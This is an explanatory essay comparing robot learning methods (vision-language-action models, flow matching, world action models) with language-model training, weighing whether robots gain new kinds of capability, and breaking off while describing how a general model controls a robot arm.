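# Robotics and machine learning: new kinds of capability or a continuation of existing algorithms?

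## What would count as a qualitatively new capability?

In robot learning, engineers train a model on data to choose a robot's movements, instead of writing the movements out by hand. Learning algorithms have controlled robots for decades, as Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues point out in "A roadmap for AI in robotics" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). The recent change is that many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). To make a VLA, engineers start with a vision-language model, which learns from images and text and answers in text, and train it further to output movements.

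People disagree about whether this gives robots a new kind of capability or only more of what learning algorithms already did. The disagreement is partly about robots, but a surprising amount of it is about what "new" means.

### Three ways to make a robot pick up a cup

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors measure the scene and its body, it selects an action, its motors carry out the action, and its sensors then measure the changed scene. The robot selects actions using a policy, a function that maps what it senses, and any instruction it receives, to its next actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) build their whole survey, *Physical AI*, around this loop because a robot's mistakes alter its later inputs.

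The policy usually sends its instructions to a controller, a faster program that turns "move the hand three centimetres left" into motor commands and corrects small deviations on the way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose planner produces a new path about ten times a second while its flight controller runs about 200 times a second.

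Now suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup.

In **hand-programmed control**, an engineer writes the policy as rules: find the centre of the cup in the camera image, move the gripper above it, descend, close the fingers to a set width, lift. The rules can include feedback. Even a factory welding robot corrects its motion as it goes, as Gammelli and colleagues note, but it is reliable largely because engineers arranged the factory around it. A cup that always stands upright on the same spot is easy to pick up this way, but in a kitchen the engineer would have to foresee every position, shape and obstruction, and writing down an action for every possible state soon becomes intractable.

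**Imitation learning.** Here a person shows the robot what to do. Often an operator steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation) through many pickups while a computer records the images and the motions. Training then adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to whatever the person did in each recorded situation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the quantity to minimise is

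$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, $h$ is the recent history of observations, $g$ is the task and $a$ is the demonstrator's action. The engineer never has to say how firmly to hold a wet cup, since the demonstrations already contain the answer.

Human demonstrations can also mislead a policy. Some people take a cup by the handle and others by the rim, and a policy that averages the two may grip neither. Newer training methods can keep the two options separate. Drift is harder to fix. A skilled operator seldom misses, so the recordings contain few near-misses. When the robot's hand lands a centimetre off, the policy faces a situation outside its training data, its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Roboticists call this covariate shift. A standard remedy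 is an algorithm named DAgger, in which the robot acts, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data.

**Reinforcement learning.** Nobody needs to demonstrate anything. The engineer writes a reward, say 1 if the cup ends up held above the table and 0 otherwise, and the robot tries things. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, by maximising

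$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an attempt lasting $T$ steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The hard parts are now scoring and practice. A reward for the cup's height alone could teach the arm to flick it into the air. Some goals resist scoring altogether: a computer can work out the distance to a cup from positions, but Gao and colleagues observe that whether the cup is clean takes other evidence. And practice breaks cups, so much of it happens in simulation, where the physics is only approximate. In one cabinet-handling experiment that they describe, training in an exact digital copy of the scene gave 100% success in simulation and 25% on the real robot. Training across a range of loosely similar scenes raised the real figure to 90%.

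Engineers combine these methods freely. HIL-SERL, a training system that Gao and colleagues also cover, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations, lets the robot practise for reward, and has a person take over when things go wrong. Its mean success rate was 100%, against 49.7% for the imitation baseline.

### Two views of what a body adds

On the continuity view, everything just described is an algorithm that uses data to improve a function, and a robot powered by a VLA is one more such function. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, credits behaviour cloning to work from 1988 and describes today's large robot models as scaled-up versions of it, following the success of the same approach in language and vision. A robot that could clear any kitchen table would be a monumental achievement and could change how millions of people work. On this view, it would still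 be incremental in kind, because researchers already had the learning procedure.

The embodiment view holds that a body, touch or physical feedback provides something that scaling up existing methods does not. Billard and colleagues, eleven roboticists from eleven research groups, warn against expecting robotics to advance as Go did, where a program surpassed human players after playing enormous numbers of games against itself. A robot has more possible states, no ready supply of training data, and far fewer opportunities to fail safely. They favour combining learning with prior knowledge of the robot's dynamics and with control methods that have provable guarantees.

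The physical details give this view much of its appeal. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a different work from the survey by Gao's group with the same main title, points out that replacing a rigid fingertip with a soft pad changes both the grip and the measurements returned during contact. The same command therefore no longer has the same effect. Timing also matters, because a sharp image of the cup that arrives after the cup has slipped cannot save that grasp, though it may be useful for later training. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land.

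Much of the case for the embodiment view is weaker than it sounds, though, because it concerns the supply of data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that developers of language models inherited a vast body of text written for other reasons, whereas records of contact, failure and recovery do not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) uses stronger wording, saying that scaling touch "differs fundamentally from scaling vision" because a tactile reading depends on the sensor, its calibration, the speed of contact and the robot's own motion as well as on the object. Yet it concludes that, in practice, the variety of interactions matters more than the number of samples. Someone who holds the continuity view can accept all of this and reply that the solution is to collect the right data. The cabinet experiment fits that reply fairly well, since more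 varied practice closed most of the gap.

The embodiment view is a real rival only if it claims that present methods would fall short even if enough data were available. There is some support for this claim. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) locates the remaining work in control and contact, which are closer to execution than the object knowledge that internet data provide, though it also treats the scarcity of physical data as a large part of the problem. Billard and colleagues say the field lacks a good algorithm for transferring a robot's skills after a small change to its body, such as a new gripper, without retraining or human help. Either side could cite their article, though, because they also say that principles similar to those behind the transformer, the network design underlying language models, may lead to step changes in robotics, and they ask what built-in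 structure robot learning would need for that.

Specialists have not settled this question. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cites a 2025 debate in *Science Robotics* titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?" It also cites a 2025 article by Ken Goldberg, one of Billard's co-authors, on closing a 100,000-year "data gap" with good old-fashioned engineering.

### Method, ability and effect

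Calling progress in robotics "incremental" can mean three things: the learning algorithms are the same as before (continuity of method), what robots can do grows without jumps (continuity of ability), or the consequences for the world arrive gradually (continuity of effect). Evidence for one of these is not enough to establish another.

In a hypothetical café, a robot handles 500 cups a shift. Over several years, its success rate rises gradually from 98% to 99.9% as it trains on more data with the same algorithm. At 98% it fumbles ten cups a shift, so somebody has to stand next to it. At 99.9% it fumbles one cup every two shifts. At some point in between, the owner decides that one person can watch a dozen robots, so gradual improvement has led to a sudden change in staffing.

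A new method, a jump in ability and an abrupt change in results don't always occur together. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, collected historical cases to learn how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. Penicillin was a new treatment for syphilis, but its effect was fairly smooth, with no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In chess, ability rose smoothly while the results of matches against humans changed abruptly. The rating of the best program on a Swedish list shows no jump worth ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018, although computers went from losing to the world champion to beating everyone in that period.

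AlexNet is the case closest to robot learning. This deep neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, and much of the field changed its methods as a result. Yet its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend is based on only two years of contest results, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it shows how a turning point in method can look unremarkable on a graph of performance.

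Proof that robots and chatbots share their algorithms would show that the methods are continuous, but not whether abilities will improve suddenly or how fast jobs will change.

### Counting a jump in years

For ability and effect there is a way to put a number on "abrupt". AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what extrapolation predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. If a quantity has been rising at a rate $r$ per year, stood at $y_0$ in year $t_0$, and reaches $y_1$ in year $t_1$, the size of the jump is

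$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

Suppose the best robots' success rate on a fixed set of unfamiliar cups has been rising by 2 points a year and stood at 58% last year. The forecast for this year is 60%, but a new robot scores 80%. The jump is ten years, because the extra 20 points would have taken ten years at the previous rate.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Of 38 historical trends, 20 contained a substantial jump and 15 a large one. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are probably higher than the typical rate.

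The inputs to this arithmetic are judgement calls, and the choice of metric matters enormously. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak. Jumps may be more common in metrics that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in metrics nearer to the product's purpose. Of 16 single-feature trends, 13 contained a substantial jump, compared with two of the six trends nearer to the purpose, and neither of those two jumps was large. The samples are small and hand-picked, but the distinction is still useful when judging a demonstration. Cups washed per hour of human attention is much closer to a robot's purpose than the number of cups it grips in a laboratory, which is a single feature.

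The number of jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Where the trend starts matters too. Land speed records contain no ten-year jump against a single straight line, but four against a series of shorter ones. Finally, a researcher has to decide whether the old trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be surprising. AI Impacts calls jumps that pass this check "robust", and found ten events that produced a large, robust one.

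Discontinuities are harder to identify in robotics because so many of its results are percentages. If success on a task has been rising by 10 points a year, a ten-year jump would require a score 100 points above the forecast, which the scale has no room for. If success has been rising by half a point a year, 5 points are enough. The measure therefore detects jumps most easily where progress has been slow. It cannot be applied to new benchmarks, because AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points before it will judge a third. HIL-SERL's 50-point gain over imitation is not a discontinuity in this sense either, because it compares two training methods rather than a series of results over time.

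*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. The historical record includes both sudden jumps and lasting increases in speed. Around 1987, the highest known superconducting temperature jumped by 140 years' worth of progress, and its rate of increase rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Under AI Impacts' rules, two surprising points in a row are generally enough to start a new, steeper trend at the third. A sustained tenfold increase in the rate at which robots improve would therefore count as a jump or two at the start, after which the new pace would become the expected trend.

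### A difference in kind

A ten-year jump in progress could still be progress of the same kind. The other candidate test for a break is a change in the kind of behaviour. The classic source for the idea that an increase in quantity alone can cause such a change is Anderson's (1972) physics essay *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that one can therefore work out from those laws how large things behave. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

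His opening example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens, and quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen slip through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out some thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of that frequency. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. For a molecule as large as sugar, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip. Living things make sugar molecules that all twist the same way, and the molecules stay that way. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but knowing the laws doesn't make the large-scale behaviour obvious. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it.

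If the same laws can yield new properties at a larger scale, then systems that use the same algorithm do not necessarily have the same kind of ability. This is a problem for a careless version of the continuity view, on which the same algorithm always means the same kind of ability.

Anderson's argument doesn't support the embodiment view either. His new behaviour comes from more of the same ingredient, whereas the embodiment view holds that more of the same will not be enough. The two make opposite predictions about what happens when somebody builds a larger robot model on more data, but the phrase "qualitatively new" covers both. Machine learning researchers call the outcome that resembles Anderson's an emergent ability, meaning one that larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody could predict from the smaller models' results.

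A difference in kind is a vaguer test than a count of years. Anderson's series of molecules has no obvious dividing line, since the flipping slows from one molecule to the next. He says that a sharp transition exists only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles, which an atomic nucleus only approaches. Robot models are finite too. The answer also depends on how one describes the behaviour. A robot that tightens its grip on a slipping cup has a new ability if the list of tasks includes "recovery", but only a slightly better success rate if the list includes just "pick up the cup". Anderson also doubted how far his argument extends, writing that there may be no useful parallel between the simple physical cases and truly complex biological or cultural ones. His essay gives good reason to think that quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour, but it is not evidence that this happens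 in robots.

The test is more useful if someone states beforehand what the smaller robot cannot do, and then checks. Even then, a robot that fails every trial may just succeed too rarely for anyone to have noticed. If it fails to save a slipping cup in all 200 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual 95% confidence bound.

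## Does a learning robot run on the same algorithms as a language model?

Whether robot learning uses existing methods is easier to check than whether its abilities or effects are new, because checking the methods requires no forecast. One can examine a recent robot model for components that language models lack. π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, is a good example because Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe its workings in detail in *π0.7*.

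### One control cycle

Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot to peel vegetables. The inputs are images from up to four cameras, each with up to six frames of recent history taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. A text prompt gives the task, the next small step ("pick up the peeler"), and a few notes on how to do it, such as the desired speed.

The model turns all of this into one sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, which the network represents as a long list of numbers. π0.7 represents images and joint positions as lists of the same kind, so they fit into the same sequence as the words. The sequence then passes through the backbone, the large pretrained part of the model. The backbone is Gemma3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that Google released openly and Physical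 Intelligence trained further.

The action expert, a smaller transformer with 860 million parameters, then uses the backbone's internal results to output an action chunk, which here means 50 consecutive actions. Most of the robots take 50 actions a second, so for them a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions before a new chunk replaces the rest.

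A conventional controller then drives the motors towards the targets in the chunk. Ai and colleagues use a proportional-derivative controller, which in its textbook form is a single line:

$$u = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the target position the policy sets for a joint, $q$ is the measured position, $\dot q$ is the joint's speed and $u$ is the effort the motor applies. The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it to the target and a damper were slowing it down. An engineer sets the constants $K_p$ and $K_d$. If the policy specifies where the hand should go instead of the joint angles, an inverse kinematics program first calculates which angles would put the hand there.

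Computing a chunk on one H100, a data-centre chip, takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest configuration and up to 127 with the image history and goal pictures switched on. The goal pictures come from a separate 14-billion-parameter network that Physical Intelligence adapted from the image generator BAGEL. Given the current scene and the next step, this network generates a picture of what the cameras should show once the step is complete. Each picture takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, so the arms keep moving while it is being generated.

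### Two objectives side by side

A language model's basic training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a token in a text and $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. π0.7's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is a recorded action chunk, $o_{t-T:t}$ is the recent history of observations and $C_t$ is the prompt.

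The sum in the language model's formula is the log-probability of the whole text, so both formulas are maximised by adjusting the parameters to make the recorded output as probable as possible, given its context. The robot's formula is also the behaviour cloning loss from the cup example, with its sign flipped and a chunk in place of a single action. One could equally call the first stage of a chatbot's training behaviour cloning of people who write.

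The largest part of π0.7, its backbone, learns about movement the way a language model learns about text. Engineers use a scheme called FAST to rewrite each recorded chunk of movement as a string of discrete tokens, and the backbone learns to predict those tokens with the same loss that language models use for words. The action expert trains at the same time but by a different method, flow matching, and the corrections computed from its errors never reach the backbone. Flow matching improves an approximate lower bound on the action expert's log-likelihood, because nobody can compute that log-likelihood directly.

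Ai and colleagues claim the context $C_t$ as their contribution. Earlier models in the series received little more than a short description of the task. π0.7's training data include slow demonstrations, failures, attempts by earlier models and videos of people, and a policy trained naively on this mixture would average good and bad technique. Each robot recording is therefore labeled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time the operator's software requests quality 5, no mistakes and high speed, much as a user might ask a chatbot for a concise answer in good English.

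The notes seem to matter. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, with and without notes. The models trained with notes kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the extra data sometimes made the models without notes worse. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers this training recipe, not the architecture, the decisive factor.

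The Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi uses the same basic design as Physical Intelligence. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives practically the same log-likelihood formula. The backbone of Xiaomi's model is another openly available vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and a smaller transformer attached to it produces chunks by flow matching. Xiaomi's engineers mix in ordinary next-token prediction on images and text so that the backbone retains what it learned before robot training. Unlike Physical Intelligence, they train the backbone to output several candidate chunks as continuous numbers, and correct only the closest one.

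### From actions as text to flow matching

In *RT-2*, a Google DeepMind project, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of making a vision-language model output movements. They wrote the robot's actions as text. Each action specified a change in the hand's position along three axes, a rotation about three axes, the opening of the gripper and whether to stop. They divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 steps, so each action became eight integers, and trained the model to answer with those integers when asked what the robot should do. One of their two base models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to represent these steps.

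RT-2 therefore needed no new parameters, which makes it a strong example of continuity of method. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was slow, running on a cloud service and producing one to three actions a second. Brohan and colleagues also reported that training on web data taught the model new uses for its movements, such as placing an object next to a particular icon, but no movements beyond those in the robot recordings.

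A year later, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, kept the pretrained backbone but changed the output. To PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, they added an action expert with 300 million. It generated 50 actions at a time as continuous numbers, which was enough to control robots at up to 50 actions a second. They also followed the training order used for language models, starting with a large and varied body of data and then using a smaller, carefully chosen one. They say the ingredients came from recent work and the combination was new.

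Flow matching, the method behind those continuous numbers, teaches a network to turn random noise into a valid output by small steps. During training, the computer takes a recorded action chunk $A$, draws a chunk of random numbers $\varepsilon$ and mixes them:

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded chunk. As $\tau$ rises, the mixture moves in a straight line, with a velocity equal to its derivative, $A - \varepsilon$. The network receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the robot's observations $o$, and has to predict that velocity. Training minimises the squared error

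$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \tau) - (A - \varepsilon)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

At run time there is no recorded action. The computer starts from fresh noise, uses the network to compute a velocity, moves the noise a small step in that direction, and repeats the last two steps.

Take a chunk consisting of a single number. The noise is −0.5 and the right action is 0.3, so the velocity is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. With steps of 0.25, each step adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the value passes through −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 before arriving at 0.3. (Black and colleagues print the target velocity as $\varepsilon - A$. That appears to be a slip, since with their own update rule it would carry the value down to −1.3.)

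In this example, a single step of 0.8 would have worked just as well, but several steps are needed when there is more than one right answer. If half the demonstrators in the earlier cup example moved the hand by +1, to the handle, and half by −1, to the rim, a network that simply minimised squared error on the action would output 0, which reaches neither. A flow-matching network also averages, but it averages velocities, and the average depends on the partly formed action. With the usual bell-curve noise, a value of 0.3 halfway through has a 77% chance of having come from a +1 recording. The average velocity at that point is about +0.47, so the value drifts towards the handle, and the further it goes, the more firmly the velocity points there. A value of −0.3 would have drifted to the rim. π0 takes ten such steps per chunk, and π0.7 and Xiaomi's model take five.

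Language models mostly don't use flow matching. Black and colleagues took it from image and video generation, so π0.7's action expert learns like an image generator, while its backbone learns like a language model.

### World action models

A rival approach does not start from a language model. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that a backbone trained on still images and captions can tell a robot what to do but not how to do it, whereas videos show many movements. Such a backbone can help a robot carry a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because the web data cover Taylor Swift and the robot data cover carrying. It can't help the robot untie a shoelace if nobody recorded that movement.

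Their model, DreamZero, which they built at the chip maker NVIDIA, predicts both the coming video and the robot's actions. The joint prediction splits into two factors:

$$\pi(o_{l:l+H}, a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l}, c, q_l) = \pi(o_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l}, c, q_l)\;\pi(a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l+H}, q_l)$$

The first factor on the right side of the equation describes how the scene will probably look over the next $H$ steps, given the images so far $o_{0:l}$, the instruction $c$ and the robot's joint state $q_l$. The second factor describes which movements $a$ would turn the present images into the predicted ones. Roboticists call this inverse dynamics. For example, if the cup slides left in the predicted video, the hand must push left.

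DreamZero handles both factors in one network. Training adds noise to the video and actions together, and the network predicts the velocity that removes it from both, as in the one-number example. After the robot carries out a chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so mistakes in the predicted video don't accumulate. Ye and colleagues report that most of the robot's failures began with a wrong video, which the arms then followed accurately.

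DreamZero is built on an existing video model, Wan2.1, which turns a still image into a video. Ye and colleagues added little besides encoders for the joint positions and actions and a decoder for the actions. *OpenWAM* (2026) describes the same procedure with four ready-made video generators of between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters. The average success rate rose with the size of the generator, although the four also differed in other ways. Ye and colleagues mention earlier models of this kind that learned from scratch or started from a VLA, and *TAPESTRY* (2026) names one, UWM, that did not start from a pretrained video model. Most of the field now focuses on video, however. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, concentrates on video-based models because of their prominence, but warns that predicting pixels may not be the best basis for control.

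The change of backbone may matter a lot in practice. DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress on ten tasks missing from its robot data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, compared with 16.3% for the better VLA. The test is NVIDIA's own and predates π0.7. The progress score also gives partial credit. With a different robot arm, DreamZero scored 49% on progress but completed only 22.5% of the attempts.

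The two approaches use similar methods, though, and are becoming more alike. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another survey, finds that they differ mainly in what each model learns from before it sees any robot data, which is images with text in one case and video in the other. π0.7 already uses an idea from the video approach, since its goal pictures show the policy a desired future. Ai and colleagues note that with a goal picture available, predicting the action becomes essentially a problem of inverse dynamics. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) runs a single policy design on backbones from a video generator, an image editor, a vision-language model and an image encoder with no language input.

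Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, put both families into one formula. A model produces some output $y$, which may be tokens, a chunk or a video with actions, and a further rule $q$ converts $y$ into the action the robot carries out. The probability that the action falls in some set $B$ is

$$\pi(B \mid h, c) = \int q(B \mid y, h, c)\, f(\mathrm{d}y \mid h, c)$$

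where $f$ is the model's distribution over outputs, $h$ is the history and $c$ is the task. This is tidy, but it is weak evidence that the methods are the same, because the formula is so general that a hand-written program would fit it too. Their description of how engineers build these models carries more weight. They find that robot learning at present "largely adapts" the sequence familiar from language models: pretraining on a huge collection, further training for the job, then deployment.

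### What a chatbot does not need

Several parts of a robot model still have no obvious counterpart in a chatbot. Each may be a new learning algorithm or engineering built around an old one.

Continuous output is the clearest algorithmic difference from a language model. A robot's joints can take any position within their range, whereas text comes in discrete units. Flow matching, which generates continuous values, was new to robots but was already used to generate images. RT-2 worked without it, but its movements were coarse and slow as a result.

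Meeting a robot's deadlines is mostly an engineering problem. A five-second pause is annoying in a chatbot, but it can make a robot arm spill what it is pouring. A plain implementation of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds per chunk, and Ye and colleagues cut that to about 150 milliseconds. They let the robot move while the next chunk was being computed, split the work between two chips, reused intermediate results and stored numbers at lower precision. Only one of the big speedups changed the training. Because a single denoising step leaves the predicted video blurred, they trained the network to find clean actions from a very noisy video, which let them drop from four steps to one. π0.7 also changes training to handle delay. The robot keeps moving while a chunk is computed, so training simulates delays of up to 12 actions, or 240 milliseconds, and the network learns to produce a chunk that joins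 smoothly onto the current movement.

Action chunks are more like text than they look, but they are generated differently. A language model produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, while π0.7's action expert works out 50 actions together. The robot can't respond to changes while it carries out a chunk. If it carries out 25 actions at 50 a second, half a second passes before it starts a new plan, and a cup can slip in less time than that. Black and colleagues took chunking from earlier robot-learning work. Control engineers have long done something similar, planning several steps ahead, carrying out the beginning of the plan and then planning again.

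Beneath the learned model, π0.7 uses conventional controllers that nobody trains. A large part of its smooth motion depends on these programs, which would be familiar to an engineer from the 1980s. This weakens the popular idea that a learning robot is simply a chatbot in a robot body.

A robot's hardware is separate from its algorithm and doesn't change what the network learns from, but it limits what the network's output can accomplish. The robots in Ai and colleagues' tests all had simple two-finger grippers, and their heavier industrial arms took 20 actions a second, while the others took 50. A policy also needs a nearby chip to run on or a good connection to a distant one.

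Feedback is a less convincing difference between robots and language models. Hong and Ren stress that, because of drift, a robot needs more than a good fit to a fixed set of recordings. This separates a robot from a program that labels photographs, but much less from a chatbot, which also builds on its own earlier words, including the mistaken ones. The remedies for drift are similar too. π0.7 trains on recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures and the moments when a person stepped in. Some of those recordings come from versions trained with reinforcement learning, a method that language-model developers also use.

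The robot-specific additions to the learning method are real but small: predicting actions in chunks, allowing for delay, and labelling recordings by quality. Ai and colleagues would probably agree, since they write that "we do not aim to propose a new architecture or model design" and describe their work as a way for VLAs to use more varied data. π0.7 adds goal pictures and a compressed memory of past images to its predecessors' design, but both come from earlier publications.

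### The "same technology" argument

It is tempting to conclude that robots built this way can't be anything fundamentally new. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A robot model and a language model have the same construction.
2. Engineers train both to reproduce recorded behaviour.
3. Systems with the same construction and training have the same kind of ability.
4. Systems with the same kind of ability change the world in the same way and at the same pace.
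5. Therefore robots that run on these models continue what language models were already doing, in method, ability and effect.

The claim that learning robots are built with the same technology as language models holds up well. Gemma3 and Qwen3-VL are the kind of network used in chatbots, and the robot models start from their trained parameters. Models like DreamZero start from video generators instead, so "language model" is too narrow a term, but they don't require a different kind of technology.

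The claim about training is true with small corrections. Flow matching optimises a bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself, and some of the recorded behaviour comes from robots rather than people. Reinforcement learning is an exception for both robots and chatbots, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The argument fails when it infers a network's abilities from how it is built and trained. Maximum likelihood specifies what the parameters should fit, but not what the network can do once it has fitted a particular body of data. There is direct evidence of how much that varies. As a comparison for DreamZero, Ye and colleagues trained two existing VLA designs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on about 500 hours of varied recordings from one type of robot. When the designs began with only their vision-language parameters, they made almost no progress, even on familiar tasks in new surroundings.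 When they began with parameters already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, the better of the two reached 27.4%. The algorithm, the architecture and the final training data were the same in both cases.

Anderson used molecules to make the same point in physics, that shared laws leave room for new behaviour. Physical Intelligence's researchers evidently also see no conflict between an existing architecture and new capabilities. The full title of the paper in which they disclaim a new architecture includes "emergent capabilities", and they report success rates of 60% to 80% on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that were absent from the training data. Whether those abilities should be called "emergent" is open to dispute, but the question can't be settled by listing π0.7's components.

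A defender could make the weaker claim that familiar algorithms at least lead to gradual improvement. That might be true, but showing it would require measurements of robots, because the smooth, predictable curves that people have in mind come from language models, and Hong and Ren note that the evidence for such curves is less rigorous elsewhere. Somebody impressed by how quickly chatbots improved could also use the same premise to argue the opposite, that robots use the same technology and will therefore improve just as quickly. A premise that can be used to argue for both "nothing new here" and "expect a rapid takeoff" can't give much support to either.

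A robot model's abilities are even weaker evidence of its practical effect. Physical Intelligence now sells its models much as language-model companies do. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a trial service in which customers upload recordings from their own robots, adapt a model to them and run it over a network on the company's computers. A chatbot customer can start work the same day, but the announcement notes that customers of this service must also find the right job for a robot and build the right hardware to do it.

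## How well can a general-purpose AI model control a robot?

A VLA learns first from images and text and then from robot recordings, so when the robot peels a carrot, it is hard to tell which part of the skill came from which source. One way to find out is to connect a robot arm to a general-purpose model that was not trained on robot recordings, let the model choose the movements and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds often, much of the knowledge a robot needs must already be in the data that chatbots learn from. That would be better evidence for continuity than a shared training formula.

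Failure to control a robot would prove less than success, because even a model with the necessary knowledge could fail if its answers arrived too late or the commands available to it were clumsy.

For years nobody could run this test in an interesting way. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps but left the movements to other software. That changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as a model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Astra was also good at 3D modelling, which made people wonder whether it could control robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video of it using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture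 of the Golden Gate Bridge, after five iterations.

### Did Astra learn from robots?

If OpenAI put robot recordings into the training data, Astra would be something like an unusually large VLA, and its success would be weak evidence about what a model can learn from text and images alone.

Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, says that Astra needed no special robot training. This is the outlet's wording, not a disclosure by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the European Union's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Astra is therefore not an older chatbot with robot training added, but its own training data could still have included robot data. This is plausible, since OpenAI employs roboticists.

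The indirect evidence is ambiguous. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation, gave two other general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, the same robot interface, and they did much worse than Astra. Better spatial reasoning would explain Astra's advantage as well as robot data would. The result also shows that being a language model isn't enough to give a model this ability.

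Some of Astra's mistakes are weak evidence that it relies on spatial reasoning. In one experiment it repeatedly tried to pick objects out of a cup that its gripper couldn't reach into, when it could have poured them out. A model with a lot of robot practice would probably not do that. But the case for shared knowledge depends on the assumption that Astra wasn't trained on robot data, which hasn't been confirmed.

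### How a text model moves an arm

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, ran more than 2,000 trials in simulation and on a real robot. Their software gives Astra camera images, the position of the arm and the instruction. Astra reasons in text and then issues a command for each arm, which consists of four parts:

$$a = (\Delta p,\ \Delta q,\ g,\ M)$$

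Here $\Delta p$ is a shift of the hand in metres, $\Delta q$ is a rotation, $g$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the gripper's opening, and $M$ is the largest number of steps the controller may take. The controller works out the target from the hand's present position $p_{\text{start}}$ and orientation $q_{\text{start}}$:

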